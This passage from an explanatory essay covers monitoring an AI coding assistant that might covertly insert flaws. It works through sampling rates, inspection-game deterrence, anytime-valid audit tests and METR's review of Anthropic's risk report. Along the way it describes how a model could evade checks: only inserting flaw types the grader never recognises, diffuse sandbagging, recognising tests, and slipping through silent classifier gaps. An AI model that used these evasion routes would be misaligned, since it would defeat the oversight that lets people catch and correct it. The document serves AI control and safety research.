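| 100% | 80% | Over 99.9% | 1.3 |

The coding assistant with p = 0.001 inserts ten flaws in 10,000 programs. Checking 5% of them gives the company about a one in three chance of noticing at least one.

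The average of 25 does not depend on how common triggers were in the pre-release tests, unlike the bound from those tests. It doesn't depend on the defection rate either, because a model that defects more rarely takes longer to reach its 25th defection. If the company withdraws the assistant at the first confirmed catch, it can expect at most about 25 flaws, however many customers there are. If confirming a flag takes a week and customers receive 5,000 programs in that time, the assistant inserts another five flaws.

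The calculation assumes that the grader has an independent 80% chance of recognising each flaw. But a grader might instead always recognise eight of ten kinds of flaw and never recognise the other two. If the assistant always inserts one of those two, the company will never catch it, however large a share it checks. If the assistant picks one of the ten kinds at random and always uses it, the chance of ever catching it is at most 80%.

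Checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous requests, affecting the category of known chemical and biological weapons. During such a gap, fr is zero for whatever the filter no longer covers, and a lack of flags looks like good behaviour. Regularly sending planted failures through the live system would quickly reveal a complete breakdown, since the number caught should stay close to fr times the number planted.

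Partial checking works well against harm that builds up over many acts. One insecure program among thousands may do little damage before someone repairs it, and catching the 25th flaw prevents the hundreds that would have followed. Partial checking is nearly useless against a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a company's data, because it has a 4% chance of noticing the act and would do so only after the data were gone.

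For irreversible acts, only a check before execution prevents the harm, and it has to cover every such act. Even then, a check with 80% recall lets through one in five harmful acts. It also delays harmless acts, about 10,000 of them if it screens a million actions with a false-positive rate of 1%. If only 1,000 of those actions are irreversible and the system screens just those, it delays about ten, which a person can easily review. To do this, the company must know in advance which actions it cannot undo. Control protocols for AI combine such checks with limits on what an untrusted model may do.

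Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and assesses "diffuse sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks) on its own. It also distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block actions, such as sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) and reviews of proposed code changes.

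### When does the risk of being caught deter?

The chance of being caught might deter a model that has aims of its own. Game theorists have studied this kind of deterrence since the 1960s, when they began analysing how to verify arms control treaties. In *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal a violation. They survey applications including disarmament, insurance and environmental monitoring.

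In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed a game in which an inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other side can break the rules once. The smallest case has one inspection and two periods. The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if none occurs. Both sides know whether the inspection has been used.

An inspector who always inspects in the first period invites a violation in the second, and one who always waits invites a violation in the first. So the inspector should randomise. Let x be the chance of inspecting first. If the other side violates at once, the inspector's average score is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. If it waits, it can violate safely in the second period whenever the inspection has gone, so the average score is −x. The inspector can guarantee the most by making the two equal:

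2x − 1 = −x, so x = 1/3

The inspector saves the inspection two times out of three, because an unused inspection still protects the second period. This guarantees an average score of −1/3, whereas any predictable schedule gives −1 against an opponent who knows it. For the same reason, the company should randomly choose which outputs to check and keep the choice from the model.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the inspector's aims in order. The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. Deterrence needs a large enough penalty. Let a model gain G from a defection that escapes notice and lose L if the company catches it, compared with complying. Ignoring false alarms, defecting does not pay if

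fr · L ≥ (1 − fr) · G

With fr = 4%, L has to be at least 24 times G. Checking half of all outputs lowers this to 1.5 times G. False alarms weaken deterrence because a model that complies may be penalised too. Including them changes the left side of the inequality to f(r − φ)L. The difference r − φ also appears in the Rogan–Gladen formula. It is close to zero when the grader can barely tell good outputs from bad, so the model then has little reason to comply.

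As in testing, a model that is caught mainly loses the value of staying in use, so checks deter it least when it expects to be replaced soon.

The inspector may also be tempted to stop checking. If checks are expensive and deter every violation, the inspector never finds anything and has a reason to stop, which makes violations worthwhile again. Unless the inspector commits to a strategy, the two sides settle on some checking and some violations. In a talk on a generalised version of Dresher's game, von Stengel described how an inspector who commits to a randomised strategy can induce legal behaviour for as long as inspections remain. For an AI company, this would mean fixing the share of outputs to be checked and keeping to it through long periods without finding a violation.

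### Looking at the results every day

A company that monitors its assistant will check the results continually and stop as soon as they look bad. Ordinary significance tests are not valid under this procedure because they require the number of observations to be fixed in advance, and each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who keeps recalculating the p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

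Anytime-valid tests avoid the problem by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Suppose the company can accept a defection rate of up to p₀ = 0.001 and wants an alarm if the rate is more like p₁ = 0.01. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates the stake after each checked output:

- after a defection, multiply by p₁/p₀ = 10
- after a harmless output, multiply by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) ≈ 0.991

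The average multiplier is exactly 1 if the true rate is p₀ and below 1 if the rate is lower. So a company whose assistant is acceptable cannot make money on average, whenever it decides to stop. By Ville's inequality, the probability that its stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The company can therefore check the stake after every output and raise the alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the assistant's life.

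In this example, the alarm sounds if two defections occur within about the first 180 checked outputs, or three within about the first 430. If the true defection rate is 1%, the alarm will typically take a few hundred checks to sound. Only confirmed defections should affect the stake. A grader with a 1% false-positive rate would flag harmless outputs at the same rate the company is betting on, so unreviewed flags would soon set off the alarm for a harmless assistant.

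The company can also bet in the other direction, to show that the rate is below p₀. If it bets that defections never happen, the stake reaches 20 after about 3/p₀ clean outputs, which matches the rule of three, but a single defection permanently reduces the stake to zero. If it instead bets on a rate of p₀/2, each defection only halves the stake, but reaching 20 without any defections takes about 6/p₀ outputs.

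Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to auditors who also use earlier results to choose what to check next. Because these auditors look for failures, their results can't measure the model's average failure rate, so the researchers test two other claims. The first is that every group of inputs above a minimum size meets a required score, and enough evidence against it shows that the model has a weakness. The second is that the auditor's search will find a group that falls short within a stated budget. Enough evidence against this claim means only that the model has passed this auditor's search.

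One theorem shows that an anytime-valid test of the auditor's claim cannot reliably pass a model before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a weakness later. Until then, the chance of a correct pass is no higher than the permitted chance of a wrong one. Another theorem shows that a pass implies that there are no weak groups only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor is certain to eventually find a weak group when one exists.

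In the experiments, these tests could reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. An auditor who knew where a simulated model was weak on science questions often needed only 15 to 25. Less capable auditors, with sampling plans fixed in advance, frequently passed the faulty model. The paper calls those passes mathematically correct but warns that people could mistake them for evidence of robustness. The method also worked on a real system that extracted social information from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

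These weaknesses were common, and the experiments considered only groups that made up at least 5% of inputs. The concentrated coding assistant always fails on one task in a thousand, so even a group that contained all of those tasks and made up 5% of the total would have a failure rate of only 2%. That is well below the 17% that counted as a weakness in the clinical test. An auditor could test smaller groups, but would first have to identify them.

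### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* uses several of these checks in an overall argument about catastrophic harm. The company rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, the kind a trigger set would produce. Anthropic considers unknown, severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it argues instead that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

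Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

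METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reasoning does not carry over to a more capable model. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

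The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk, like a red-teaming search that finds nothing, is less reassuring when the methods are more likely to miss a high risk.
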